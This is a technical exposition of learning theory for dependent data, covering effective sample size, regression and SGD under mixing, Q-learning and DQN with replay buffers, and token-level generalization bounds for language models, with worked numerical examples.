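The prediction was tested on a nonlinear system with 25 coordinates. At each step, the system multiplies its state by a matrix, halves any negative coordinates and adds Gaussian noise. The matrix had twelve eigenvalues equal to ρ and thirteen equal to ρ/3, with ρ either 0.9 or 0.99. For comparison, each input was drawn from a separate run of the system, which gave independent rows with the same distribution at each time step as the single trajectory. Models were fitted to 20 training sets of each kind, and their excess risk was measured on 1,000 new trajectories.

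As the series grew longer, the risk from a single trajectory approached the risk from independent rows, though this took longer with ρ = 0.99. The burn-in in the paper's theorem for such systems grows like d⁴/(1 − ρ)⁶, which exceeds a hundred billion rows here even without its constants and logarithms. The two risks therefore became close far earlier than the proof guarantees. However, the fitted model had the same form as the true system, so the experiment did not test models that are only approximately right.

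### When the class does not contain the truth

Suppose that the inputs of the repeating chain are 1 or −1 with nearly equal probability, that every label is 1, and that the learner fits Y = wX without an intercept. The best coefficient is the mean of the inputs, w = P(X = 1) − P(X = −1). Least squares estimates it by the average input over all 10,000 rows. Even though the labels are not random, dependence between the inputs makes this average only as accurate as one over about 526 independent draws.

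The residual W_t = 1 − wX_t explains this. It is a function of the input, so it does not have mean zero given X_t. The product W_t X_t equals X_t − w and has autocorrelation 0.9^k at lag k. If the learner adds an intercept, the data and their mixing time stay the same, but the class now contains the constant function 1, which fits perfectly, and the learner can find it after seeing each input value once.

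Bresler and colleagues use a larger version of this example to prove that the loss is unavoidable in the worst case. Their chain moves among 2d inputs, the positive and negative unit vectors in d dimensions, and stays put with probability 1 − η. Every label is again 1. In an unknown set of directions, the chain leaves the positive vector slightly sooner than the negative one, which makes the best coefficient in each of those directions slightly negative.

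To estimate these coefficients, a learner has to compare how quickly the chain leaves each vector. In n rows, it leaves any given vector only about nη/(2d) times, so relative differences below roughly sqrt(d/(nη)) are undetectable. The mixing time is of order 1/η, and for large enough n the excess risk of any algorithm is, for some chain in this family, at least of order

t_mix σ² d / n.

An algorithm that keeps only one row in every t_mix log n matches this up to logarithms.

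The two regimes differ in whether W_t has mean zero given the current input and the entire past. This condition can fail because the class lacks the true function, as above. Even when the class contains f, it can fail because the noise persists, as it does when labels repeat. So a correctly specified model is not quite enough, because the model also has to capture everything about the next label that the current input and the past could predict.

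### Replacing the mixing time with a variance

Real models usually lie somewhere between these cases. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, drop the assumption on the noise and let W_t be whatever the best linear predictor leaves unexplained. For a stationary β-mixing series with one label per row, they show that after a burn-in the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

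V ( d + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

Here V is the variance of the sum of W_t X_t over a block, divided by the block length and taken in the direction where it is largest. With inputs scaled as before, V equals σ² when the noise is fresh and has constant variance. Otherwise V includes the autocorrelations of W_t X_t, much as the variance in the central limit theorem for dependent data does.

The proof uses blocks but avoids dividing n by their length in the leading term. For a sum of n terms bounded by b, in independent blocks of length k, Bernstein's inequality bounds the average by

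2 sqrt( V ln(1/δ) / n ) + 4bk ln(1/δ) / (3n).

The block length multiplies only the second term, which shrinks faster than the first. With Hoeffding's inequality, the block length would stay in the leading term for every n.

*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) extends the result from linear functions to many other classes. A plain union bound would bring the block length back, because the two terms become similar in size for functions close to the best one. To avoid this, the paper assumes that the high moments of each difference g are small whenever its mean square is small. Bounded smooth functions and many parametric models satisfy this condition. The class must also be convex or contain the true function, because otherwise least squares can converge slowly even on independent data. A list of 100 different predictors is not convex, so it must contain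 the true function.

The burn-in remains large, and for linear regression with bounded fresh noise it grows like the square of the block length. On the repeating chain, when the ten input coordinates and the noise each take the value 1 or −1 and δ = 0.05, the burn-in condition requires about 14 million rows before multiplying by its unspecified constant.

The variance V also explains why these bounds are consistent with the lower bound of Bresler and colleagues. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, V is at most the block length times the variance of a single term, with equality when the data are constant within each block. The repeating chain comes close to this case, and the lower bound uses chains of the same kind. In the worst case, these bounds therefore still depend on the mixing time through V, which is 19σ² for the repeating chain when its labels also repeat.

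The advantage comes on less extreme data. Suppose that a share m of the variance of W_t X_t on the repeating chain comes from the model's misfit and the rest from fresh noise. Then

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + 18m),

which gives about 5,300 rows for m = 5% and 1,000 for m = 50%. In the Gaussian autoregression with a = 0.9, scaled to variance 1, fitting a straight line through the origin to the noiseless function x + x² − 1 gives an n_eff of about 875, even though the mixing time is infinite.

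*Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) applies M_n and the one-sided comparison of observed and true mean squares to regression that incorporates physical knowledge. Its convergence rate again holds only after a burn-in, which comes from the one-sided comparison. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) covers losses other than squared loss for data consisting of many separate trajectories.

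### Gradient descent and replayed data

A learner can fail to use the information in its data even when the noise is fresh. Stochastic gradient descent goes through the rows in order and moves the coefficients a small step towards fitting each one:

w ← w − s ( w·X_t − Y_t ) X_t.

The method keeps the step size s fixed and returns the average of the second half of its coefficient vectors. Bresler and colleagues prove that on some chains with independent noise, its excess risk is of order s t_mix σ²d/n, while other methods achieve σ²d/n.

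For example, a chain may stay in one coordinate direction for a long time before jumping to another. During a stay, the coefficient for that direction comes to depend mostly on the most recent labels. When the chain leaves, the coefficient keeps its last value until the next visit. The average then contains many copies of one noisy value, and most of the labels have almost no effect on it.

Running many copies of the algorithm in parallel solves this problem. Each copy receives every K-th row, with K of order t_mix log n, so its inputs are nearly independent. The final answer is the average of the copies' outputs, so the noise averages out over all n rows.

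When the model is misspecified, ordinary stochastic gradient descent may not converge to the best coefficients. In an example by Bresler and colleagues, the input switches occasionally between 1/2 and −1 and the label is always 1/2. The best coefficient is −1/5, but the algorithm's average coefficient differs from it by an amount proportional to s, however long the algorithm runs. This error persists because the current coefficient and the next residual both depend on recent rows.

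The paper also studies experience replay, a reinforcement learning method that trains on stored data in random order. The paper's version fills a buffer with consecutive rows and ignores the first few so that successive buffers are nearly independent. It takes as many steps as there are rows left, each on a row drawn at random from those rows, then moves to the next buffer. At the end, it averages the coefficient vectors from the later buffers.

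The analysis of experience replay assumes a Gaussian autoregression in d dimensions with independent label noise. Successive inputs point in almost the same direction, so ordinary gradient descent keeps correcting the same combination of coefficients. Drawing inputs at random from a buffer varies the directions. The bound then depends on the square root of the mixing time instead of the mixing time itself, which shortens the burn-in and leaves a noise term of order σ²d sqrt(t_mix)/n.

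Even in the most favourable case it allows, the theorem requires a buffer of about 55,000 rows and a dimension d on the order of that number's fourth power, or about 10^19. The paper's simulation used only ten dimensions and a mixing time in the tens of thousands, and replay still reduced the error much sooner than ordinary gradient descent or keeping only widely spaced rows. The remaining factor of sqrt(t_mix) is a limitation of the algorithm or its analysis, because exact least squares does not have it after the burn-in.

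*SGD with Dependent Data* (Shen, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) shows that stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step-size schedule can match the rate for independent data without averaging its coefficients over steps. With high probability, the squared error of its latest coefficients after t rows is at most a constant times d/t. The data need not be stationary or mixing, but each new input must have mean zero given the past and vary in every direction. The repeating chain violates this condition because its next input usually repeats the last one, and the Gaussian autoregression violates it because its next input has mean aX_t. The result therefore does not contradict the lower bound of Bresler and colleagues.

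### Adding the mixing time instead of multiplying by it

Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, tries to avoid multiplying the required sample size by the mixing time, and does not rely on squared loss or fresh noise. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most L per unit of distance between examples, and let D be the largest distance between any two examples. For any waiting time τ, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's true error is at most

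(largest training loss) + 2L (average distance) + φ(τ) + L D e ln(1/δ)/(n − τ),

where e is 2.718. The average distance runs over the rows after the first τ, and for each of them it measures how far away the nearest row at least τ steps earlier is. A user can compute it from the data. If nearly every new example is close to an old one, a predictor with small losses on the old examples must also do well on new ones.

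The waiting time τ is only subtracted from n, so doubling it should require just a few more rows. This would be a large improvement for slow processes, but the proof has a gap. It first compares each row with its prediction from τ steps earlier, which is the point of waiting. It then applies an inequality about predictions from just one step earlier, as if the two were the same.

The repeating chain shows that the bound can fail. Suppose the chain draws one of two examples at distance 1 from each other, the rarer one with probability 0.002, and a predictor errs only on the rarer one. With probability 0.135, all 10,000 rows contain the common example, so the largest training loss and the average distance are both 0. For τ = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is then 0.00085, but the true error is 0.002. The bound therefore fails with probability 0.135, which exceeds the permitted 0.05.

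Splitting the rows into τ interleaved sequences repairs the proof but multiplies the last term by τ. In the example, the best choice of τ then gives a bound of about 0.045. The waiting time still does not multiply the average distance, so some of the benefit remains when the average distance is the largest term. But a slowly mixing process also takes longer to explore its range, which increases the average distance.

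The bound also uses the largest training loss where other bounds use the average, so it is useful only when the predictor fits almost every example. Maurer allows a few outliers, but this makes the logarithm in the bound larger. The process must be φ-mixing.

The examples must also lie close together, which limits the method to data with few effective dimensions. If the repeating chain draws its examples uniformly from an interval of length 1, the average distance after 10,000 rows is about 0.004. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the average distance is about 0.5. With L = 1, the distance term alone is then about 1, which is the largest possible loss.

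## Reinforcement learning from one stream of experience

Unlike the learners in the cases so far, a reinforcement learning agent influences the data it receives. At each step it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and every fixed policy turns the environment into a Markov chain with its own mixing time.

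The aim is a high total reward, where a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times its value and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Let Q*(s, a) be the largest expected total that the agent can still collect after taking action a in state s. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

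Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η ( r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and η the step size.

### A table of values from one trajectory

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, bound the number of steps after which every entry of the table is within ε of Q*. They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a fixed policy whose chain has a finite mixing time. Up to a constant and logarithms, it is enough to take

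1/( μ_min (1 − γ)^5 ε² ) + t_mix/( μ_min (1 − γ) )

steps, where μ_min is the stationary probability of the rarest state-action pair. The first term matches the known bound for independent draws from the stationary distribution. The mixing time enters only the second term, which hardly depends on ε and is therefore a one-time cost.

For an example, take a version of the repeating chain with 100 states and two actions. Whatever the agent does, the environment keeps its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws one uniformly at random. The agent chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, and the action affects only the reward. Then μ_min = 1/200 and t_mix = 14. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, on values that can reach 10, the first term is 80 million and the second is 28,000. The first term dominates by a factor of almost 3,000, and the two would be equal only at a mixing time of 40,000 steps.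 (These figures show how the terms compare, not how long to train. With δ = 0.05, the theorem's logarithms raise the total to about 13 billion steps even if its unspecified constant is 1.)

The mixing time does not multiply the first term, for two reasons. First, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier, so the random error in each update has mean zero, like the label noise in least-squares regression. Second, the step size is small, at most about 0.00003 in the example, so each entry averages over tens of thousands of visits. Those visits come in clusters because states repeat, but the average covers thousands of clusters. On a very slow chain, the step size in the theorem is even smaller, on the order of 1/t_mix.

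Qu and Wierman's bound, also from 2020, had multiplied the main term by both t_mix and a second factor of 1/μ_min. Later, *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) reduced the dependence on 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent has to look, from the fifth power to the fourth.

| Bound | Main term | Main term in the example | Separate mixing term in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
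| Qu and Wierman | t_mix/(μ_min² (1 − γ)^5 ε²) | 224 billion | none |
| Li and colleagues (2020) | 1/(μ_min (1 − γ)^5 ε²) | 80 million | 28,000 |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | 1/(μ_min (1 − γ)^4 ε²) | 8 million | 28,000 |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning (2020) | 1/(μ_min (1 − γ)^3 ε²) | 800,000 | 28,000 |

The 2021 paper also proves that ordinary Q-learning cannot improve on the fourth power, even with independent samples. In its four-state example, one state offers two identical actions. The larger of their two noisy estimates is too high on average, and this bias feeds into later updates. The last row of the table comes from the 2020 paper and applies to a modified algorithm that reduces the noise in the updates. As the main term shrinks, the mixing term goes from 0.035% to 3.5% of it.

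A step-size schedule based on visit counts achieves the 2020 bound without using t_mix, but the agent must still try every action often enough. If the agent in the example chose the second action only 1% of the time, μ_min would fall to 1/10,000 and both terms would be 50 times as large, although the mixing time would still be 14.

### Why replay buffers draw old transitions at random

A table is impractical when there are too many states to visit, as in video games played from the screen image. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained such a network with experience replay, an idea that *Multiscale replay* (2026) traces to a 1992 paper by Lin. The agent stores its most recent transitions (state, action, reward and next state) in a buffer, and each update uses a small batch drawn from it uniformly at random.

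The 2013 paper gives two statistical reasons for drawing transitions at random from a buffer. First, consecutive transitions are strongly correlated, so random draws reduce the variance of the updates. Second, the agent's current estimates determine what data it collects next. If moving left looks best, most new examples come from the left-hand side, and if the estimates then favour moving right, the training data shift to the right. A buffer smooths out these swings by averaging over the agent's behaviour at many earlier times. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, gives both reasons and adds that the feedback can trap an agent in one region of the state space.

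In the repeating chain, the variance formula shows that the average of 32 consecutive rows is as accurate as the average of 2.4 independent ones. If the agent draws 32 rows at random from a buffer of 10,000, most of them come from different runs, and their average is worth about 30 independent rows. But later batches draw on the same buffer. An average over 1,000 such batches, or 32,000 draws, is worth 518 independent rows, and no number of batches can raise this above 527, the count for the buffer itself. Replay moves the dependence from within batches to between them. As in linear regression, it can help gradient descent use the information in the stored rows, but it doesn't add any information.

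*Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers* (2022) treats the problem more generally, deriving the autocorrelation of the sampled sequence from that of the original process.

### Deep Q-learning under τ-mixing

DQN computes the targets r + γ max Q(s′, a′) with a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshes from time to time. While the copy is frozen, training is a regression problem in which the network learns the expected target for each state-action pair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) bounded the error of this procedure by replacing replay with independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to dependent batches.

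They measure dependence with a coefficient that ignores differences too fine for a smooth function to detect:

τ(k) = max over t of E[ sup over h of | E[h(X_{t+k}) given the past up to t] − E[h(X_{t+k})] | ],

where h ranges over functions whose slope is at most 1. Equivalently, τ(k) is the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the forecast distribution into the unconditional one. If the repeating chain draws its examples uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, then τ(k) = 0.9^k/3. In the process where each value is half the previous one plus half a coin toss, τ(k) = 0.5^k/3, although α(k) stays at 1/4. The coefficients that Blanchard and Zadorozhnyi used are stricter, because they take the worst past instead of averaging over pasts.

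The effective sample size n_eff is then the largest m ≤ n for which

τ( n/m, rounded down ) ≤ max( C_1/m, C_2/√m ),

with fixed constants C_1 and C_2. This is the rule for evenly spaced rows that Blanchard and Zadorozhnyi used, with the averaged coefficient in place of theirs. If τ(k) decays exponentially, n_eff is of order n/log n. For the uniform repeating chain with both constants equal to 1, it is 500 for 10,000 rows and about 26,300 for a million. That is one in 20 rows in the first case and one in 38 in the second, since longer series need wider spacing.

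The risk bound depends on the smoothness s and the effective dimension d of the hardest part of the function to learn. After K rounds of regression on batches of n rows, the average gap between Q* and the value of the learned policy is at most

C φ |A|^(1/2) / (1 − γ)² × ( (ln n)³/n )^( s/(2s + 2d) ) + 4 γ^(K+1) R_max / (1 − γ)².

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and φ measures how far the training distribution can differ from the distributions the learned policies produce. The second term comes from stopping after K rounds and soon becomes negligible. For independent data, the exponent in the first term is s/(2s + d). With s = 2 and d = 4, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4) for independent rows and n^(−1/6) for dependent ones, so halving it takes 16 times as many rows if they are independent and 64 times as many if they are dependent.

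The exponent is worse because of the inequality Halgryn and colleagues use for the fluctuations of a single network's error. They attribute it to the reduced effective sample size, but replacing n with n/log n in the independent-data rate would add only a logarithm. Let W be the logarithm of the number of networks needed to approximate the whole class. With independent data, the probability of a deviation u falls like exp(−c n u²), so a union bound over these networks allows deviations of order sqrt(W/n). The inequality for τ-mixing data has u in the exponent instead of u², giving exp(−c u √n_eff) and deviations of order W/√n_eff. The squared estimation error is therefore W²/n_eff, up to constants, instead of W/n.

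As a network's size W grows, its best possible squared error falls like W^(−2s/d). Balancing this against W/n gives a squared error of n^(−2s/(2s+d)), while balancing it against W²/n gives n^(−s/(s+d)), ignoring logarithms. The square roots of these errors have the two exponents in the risk bounds. With s = 2 and d = 4, the guarantee for n = 10,000 dependent rows has the same rate as one for n^(2/3), or about 464, independent rows. For comparison, n/ln n is about 1,086.

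No lower bound shows that this loss is unavoidable for τ-mixing data. It can probably be avoided in many cases, because the inequality of Merlevède and colleagues for exponential α-mixing keeps the squared deviation and loses only logarithmic factors.

In the theorem, n is the number of rows in one batch, not the length of the agent's experience. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 with s = 2 and d = 4 requires batches of a million rows. DQN usually trains on batches of tens or hundreds of rows and takes one gradient step per batch, while the theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting network in every round. The theorem also assumes that the noise in the targets is independent of the state and action, which is false if outcomes are less predictable in some states than in others.

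### How dependent the batches are

Halgryn and colleagues prove that a batch's dependence decays at least as fast as the trajectory's if the sampler keeps the rows in time order and never picks the same row twice. Rows k places apart in such a batch were at least k steps apart in the trajectory. Standard DQN samples with replacement, so a batch can contain the same row twice and the proof fails. With 32 draws from a buffer of 10,000, about 5% of batches contain a repeated row.

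The result gives the same limit for random draws as for consecutive rows, so it does not account for the wider spacing of random draws. The paper also proposes a sampler that joins several blocks of consecutive rows, separated by gaps shorter than the blocks. On the repeating chain, four blocks of eight rows with gaps of six have an effective sample size of 3.3, compared with about 30 for a random batch of the same size.

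The experiments used this block sampler in three standard test environments: balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a frozen lake and landing a spacecraft. To estimate τ(k), the researchers compared the distribution of what followed similar short histories with the overall distribution, then subtracted the value obtained from shuffled data. Dependence along the trajectories faded quickly in the lake and landing tasks but slowly in the pole task, where exponential decay was not evident. Within batches, dependence decayed roughly exponentially in all three tasks. These results come from single training runs and do not measure the dependence in standard DQN batches.

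### When the policy changes during training

The bounds of Li and colleagues and of Halgryn and colleagues assume that one fixed policy generated the data. In practice, the agent explores widely at first and then increasingly repeats what has worked, which can make its data mix more slowly. Suppose an environment has two rooms, and at each step the agent either stays or switches rooms. The table gives the mixing time for three policies and the number of independent observations that 10,000 steps are worth when estimating the share of time spent in one room. It also gives the two terms of the 2020 Q-learning bound for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5.

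| Probability of crossing | t_mix | n_eff for the share of time | Main term | Mixing term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10,000 | 1.6 million | 80 |
| 1% | 36 | 101 | 80 million | 72,000 |
| 0.1% | 348 | 10 | 800 million | 7 million |

Less crossing makes the rarest action rarer, which increases both terms. It also lengthens the mixing time, so the second term grows faster. An agent that moves from the first row to the last during training has no single mixing time. Its replay buffer contains transitions from many policies and has no single stationary distribution. Halgryn and colleagues name this drift as a limitation of their analysis.

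Earlier work on changing policies usually assumed that every policy mixes at some minimum speed and visits every state with some minimum frequency. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, require only that some policy can reach every state from every other, even if the agent never uses that policy. They show that Q-learning may fail to converge without this condition. Their agent sometimes acts at random and otherwise favours actions with higher estimated values, with probabilities that change smoothly as the estimates change. The number of steps needed for an expected error of ξ grows like 1/ξ² up to logarithms, as with a fixed policy. This number depends more heavily on how much the agent explores than it does with a fixed policy, but the agent's behaviour improves as it learns.

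The proof replaces the mixing argument with the Poisson equation. Let P be the transition operator of the current policy's chain and let g be a function with mean zero under its stationary distribution. The equation h − Ph = g has a solution h, which gives

g(X_k) = [ h(X_{k+1}) − Ph(X_k) ] + [ h(X_k) − h(X_{k+1}) ].

The first bracket has mean zero given the past. Under a fixed policy, the second brackets cancel when summed over steps, except for the first and last values of h. If the policy changes, h changes too, and each step leaves a remainder whose size depends on how much h has changed. Slow mixing can make h large and sensitive to the policy.

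The action probabilities must therefore change smoothly. Under the ε-greedy rule, which DQN uses, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks one at random. When the two highest estimates are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can switch the preferred action and change h abruptly. Nanda and Chen know of no finite-time analysis of tabular Q-learning under this rule.

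## Tokens as training examples for language models

A language model predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, contains about nine billion tokens in about eight million documents. The sample size in a bound can be the number of documents, the number of tokens (about 1,100 times as large), or the number of tokens divided by a mixing time.

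### Counting documents

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) treats each document as one example. A document's loss, in bits per token, is the average of −log2 of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The tokens within a document may depend on each other in any way, as long as the documents are independent.

There are far too many possible language models to treat them all alike, so each model h gets a prior probability P(h), as in a PAC-Bayes bound. With m documents and losses in an interval of length Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

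R(h) ≤ r(h) + Δ sqrt( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2m) ).

The prior assigns higher probability to models with short descriptions. If a file of C bits can reproduce the model, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 plus a small correction, so the bound is better for models that compress well.

The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and a 10% weight on the uniform guess, Δ is 18.8 bits. Uniform guessing alone gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so any bound above that is vacuous.

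GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, stored here at four bits each. With eight million documents as the sample size, the square-root term is about 87 bits per token. Bringing it below 10 bits would require compressing the model to about 6.5 million bits, or 0.8 megabytes, which is 1/76 of the four-bit file. Using nine billion tokens as the sample size instead would give 2.6 bits without further compression.

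Lotfi and colleagues achieved the necessary compression with SubLoRA, which changes how the model is trained. It learns a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection expands into low-rank changes to a randomly initialised network. The random seed and the short list are enough to reproduce the model. SubLoRA gave the first informative bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million parameters, but the compressed models generated ungrammatical text.

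Treating documents as independent is an assumption. Lotfi and colleagues point out that random draws from a fixed collection are independent even if the collection is full of near-copies. But a guarantee based on such draws applies only to that collection. For a guarantee about web text in general, pages from the same site are dependent, like clustered test questions, so the number of documents overstates the number of independent examples.

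### Counting every token

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, proved a bound in which m is the number of tokens. Let L_i(h) be the loss of model h on token i. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

average of E[ L_i(h) given tokens 1 to i − 1 ] ≤ average of L_i(h) + Δ sqrt( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2m) ).

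Both averages run over the m tokens. If the range Δ_i of the loss varies from token to token, Δ is the root mean square of these ranges.

The proof uses Azuma's inequality. Let Z_i be the expected loss on token i, given the earlier tokens, minus the actual loss. Z_i has mean zero whatever the earlier tokens were, so the Z_i form a martingale difference sequence. As with independent data, the proof bounds the mean of exp(t Σ Z_i), which is a product with one factor per token. With the earlier tokens held fixed, the last factor has mean at most exp(t²Δ_m²/8) by Hoeffding's inequality. This bound does not depend on the earlier tokens, so it can be taken outside the average. Repeating the step for each earlier token gives the bound exp(t² Σ Δ_i²/8), the same as for independent data, without any assumption about mixing.

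Markov's inequality and a union bound complete the proof, with a failure probability of P(h)δ for each model.

One detail of the proof needs repair. The best t depends on the sum of squares of the ranges Δ_i, which are random in the experiments because the share of the uniform guess varies with the context. Fixing a grid of values for t in advance and taking a union bound over it solves this. A grid of 1,000 values adds about 7 to a logarithm that is in the hundreds of millions for GPT-2 small, so the reported bounds hardly change.

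Lotfi and colleagues evaluated the bound for existing models after reducing only the precision of their parameters. They used OpenWebText for GPT-2. For LLaMA2, which they stored at two bits per parameter, they used Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Bound on bits per token | Bound on error rate of the top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 billion | 7.61 | 74.8% |
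| GPT-2, 355 million | 9 billion | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 58.3% |

All of these bounds are informative, since guessing has a loss of about 15 bits and is almost always wrong. But the bounds are worse for larger models, even though those models predict better. At two bits per parameter, the square-root term adds about 6 percentage points to the bound on the error rate for the smallest LLaMA2 model and about 20 for the largest.

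The bounds also cover more than simple word statistics. The best bound for a table of next-token frequencies was 10.5 bits, using one preceding token. With four preceding tokens, the table became so large that its bound rose to 22.4 bits. GPT-2 small achieved a bound of 7.9 bits with four preceding tokens and 7.6 bits with 1,024.

### Old contexts and new ones

The token bound limits the expected loss on a new next token after a context already in the data. It does not limit the loss on new contexts, which R(h) measures in the document bound.

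The repeating chain shows how much this matters. Given the past, the expected loss on the next row is 0.9 times the current loss plus 0.1 times the true error. Averaged over the series, the left side of the bound is almost exactly 0.9 r(h) + 0.1 R(h). With 100 predictors, 10,000 rows and δ = 0.05, Azuma's inequality says that this exceeds r(h) by at most 0.0195, the same ε as for independent data. Solving for the true error gives

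R(h) ≤ r(h) + 0.195,

which corresponds to 100 independent examples. The same 10,000 rows therefore count as 10,000 examples for predicting the next row after a known history, but as only 100 for predicting a fresh example.

Text is less repetitive, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity they bound is still a meaningful test. They estimated the distribution of the next token with a LLaMA2 model and found that it was spread over many possibilities, especially at the start of a sentence. A model therefore can't do well on new next tokens just by memorising the old ones. They also estimated the bounded quantity for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with perplexity, a standard measure of prediction loss. But four sizes is a small sample, and almost any quantity that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with both.

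In some applications, old contexts are the ones that matter. For example, designers of therapeutic antibodies often start from a known sequence and look for promising mutations, so they need a model's predictions after known sequences. For a model with 94 million parameters trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

Extending the token bound to new contexts would also require bounding the difference between the contexts in the corpus and those in new documents, for every model at once. The documents are the independent units in that step, so the standard argument would again divide the length of the model's description by the number of documents. Lotfi and colleagues suggest future work that combines independence between documents with dependence inside them.

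### A tighter bound from the variance

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same quantity but replace Azuma's inequality with one that takes the variance into account, like the inequality of David Freedman on which they build. Let C be the length of the model's description divided by the number of tokens, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The gap is then at most about

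ΔC + v sqrt(C),

where v measures how far the loss on each token typically is from the loss that the model itself expected. This expectation depends only on the model and the context, so everything in the bound can be computed from the data. If v is small, the gap shrinks in proportion to C instead of its square root.

The models in the paper have about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At three bits per parameter, C is about 1/9 and the range of the loss is about 11 nats. The term ΔC is then about 1.2 nats, whereas Azuma's inequality would give 2.6. After adding the penalties for smoothing and lower precision, Finzi and colleagues get a total of about 1.8 nats for a typical model whose training loss is about 2 nats.

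They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family with public training data, and it improved with model size. If the ratio of tokens to parameters and the precision are fixed, C stays constant, so the improvement comes from a smaller v and a smaller loss of accuracy at four bits per parameter. C itself may also fall. The training loss in excess of its final value, summed over training, limits how much information the model took from the data. In their measurements, this limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It is looser than counting parameters for the Pythia models, but the trends cross at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

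Using the variance would also help on the repeating chain. For a predictor that errs half the time, the next loss given the past has a variance of only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a fresh example. With this exact variance, Freedman's inequality lowers ε for the true error from 0.195 to about 0.088. About 500 independent examples would give the same ε, close to the 526 given by the spectral bound. But converting to the true error requires a known λ. For real text, Finzi and colleagues bound only the gap for each token in its training context, and they state that the step to whole new sequences is not yet fully understood.

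### Discounting tokens by a mixing time

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, bound the loss on new sequences directly. The data are N independent sequences of T tokens, and each token depends on at most the ρ tokens before it. The model also sees ρ tokens, its vocabulary has d tokens, and its raw scores for them lie between −B and B. The expected gap between test and training loss is then at most

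( 2B(1 + 2ρ) + ln d ) sqrt( τ_min I / (2NT) ).

I is the mutual information between the training data and the learned model, which measures how much the model reveals about its data. For a finite class it is at most ln|H|. The effective sample size is NT/τ_min, where

τ_min = the smallest value over δ of τ(δ) × ( (2 − δ)/(1 − δ) )²

and τ(δ) is the number of steps after which the distributions from any two starting states are within total variation distance δ.

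The formula comes from dividing the chain into blocks of length τ(δ). Suppose two copies of the chain agree up to some block and differ inside it. They may also differ in the next block, but with a suitable coupling they differ in the block after that with probability at most δ, in the following one with probability at most δ², and so on. These bounds add up to 1 + 1 + δ + δ² + … = (2 − δ)/(1 − δ). On the repeating chain, the best block length is six and τ_min is about 59, so 10,000 rows count as about 170 independent ones. The factor is at least 4 even for independent data, so the effective sample size from this method is never more than a quarter of the number of tokens.

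Context length affects the bound in two ways. Changing one token alters the loss on that token and on up to ρ later tokens whose contexts contain it, which produces the factor 1 + 2ρ. Longer-range dependence in the data can also slow mixing, which raises τ_min.

The second effect needs care, because a series in which each token depends on several earlier ones is not a Markov chain. For example, suppose a sequence of fair coin tosses in which each toss repeats the one two steps before. Given only the current toss, the next is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so a mixing time based on single tokens is 1, although an endless sequence contains only two independent tosses. The theorem would then imply that the gap vanishes as T grows, but a learner that always predicts the more frequent result would be a counterexample.

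A second version of the bound avoids this problem by using the mixing time of the whole history (the last ρ tokens together), which removes the factor 1 + 2ρ. But a history keeps its newest token for ρ − 1 further steps, so two histories that differ in that token can't become similar until it drops out. The new τ_min is therefore at least 4ρ, and the effective sample size is at most NT/(4ρ).

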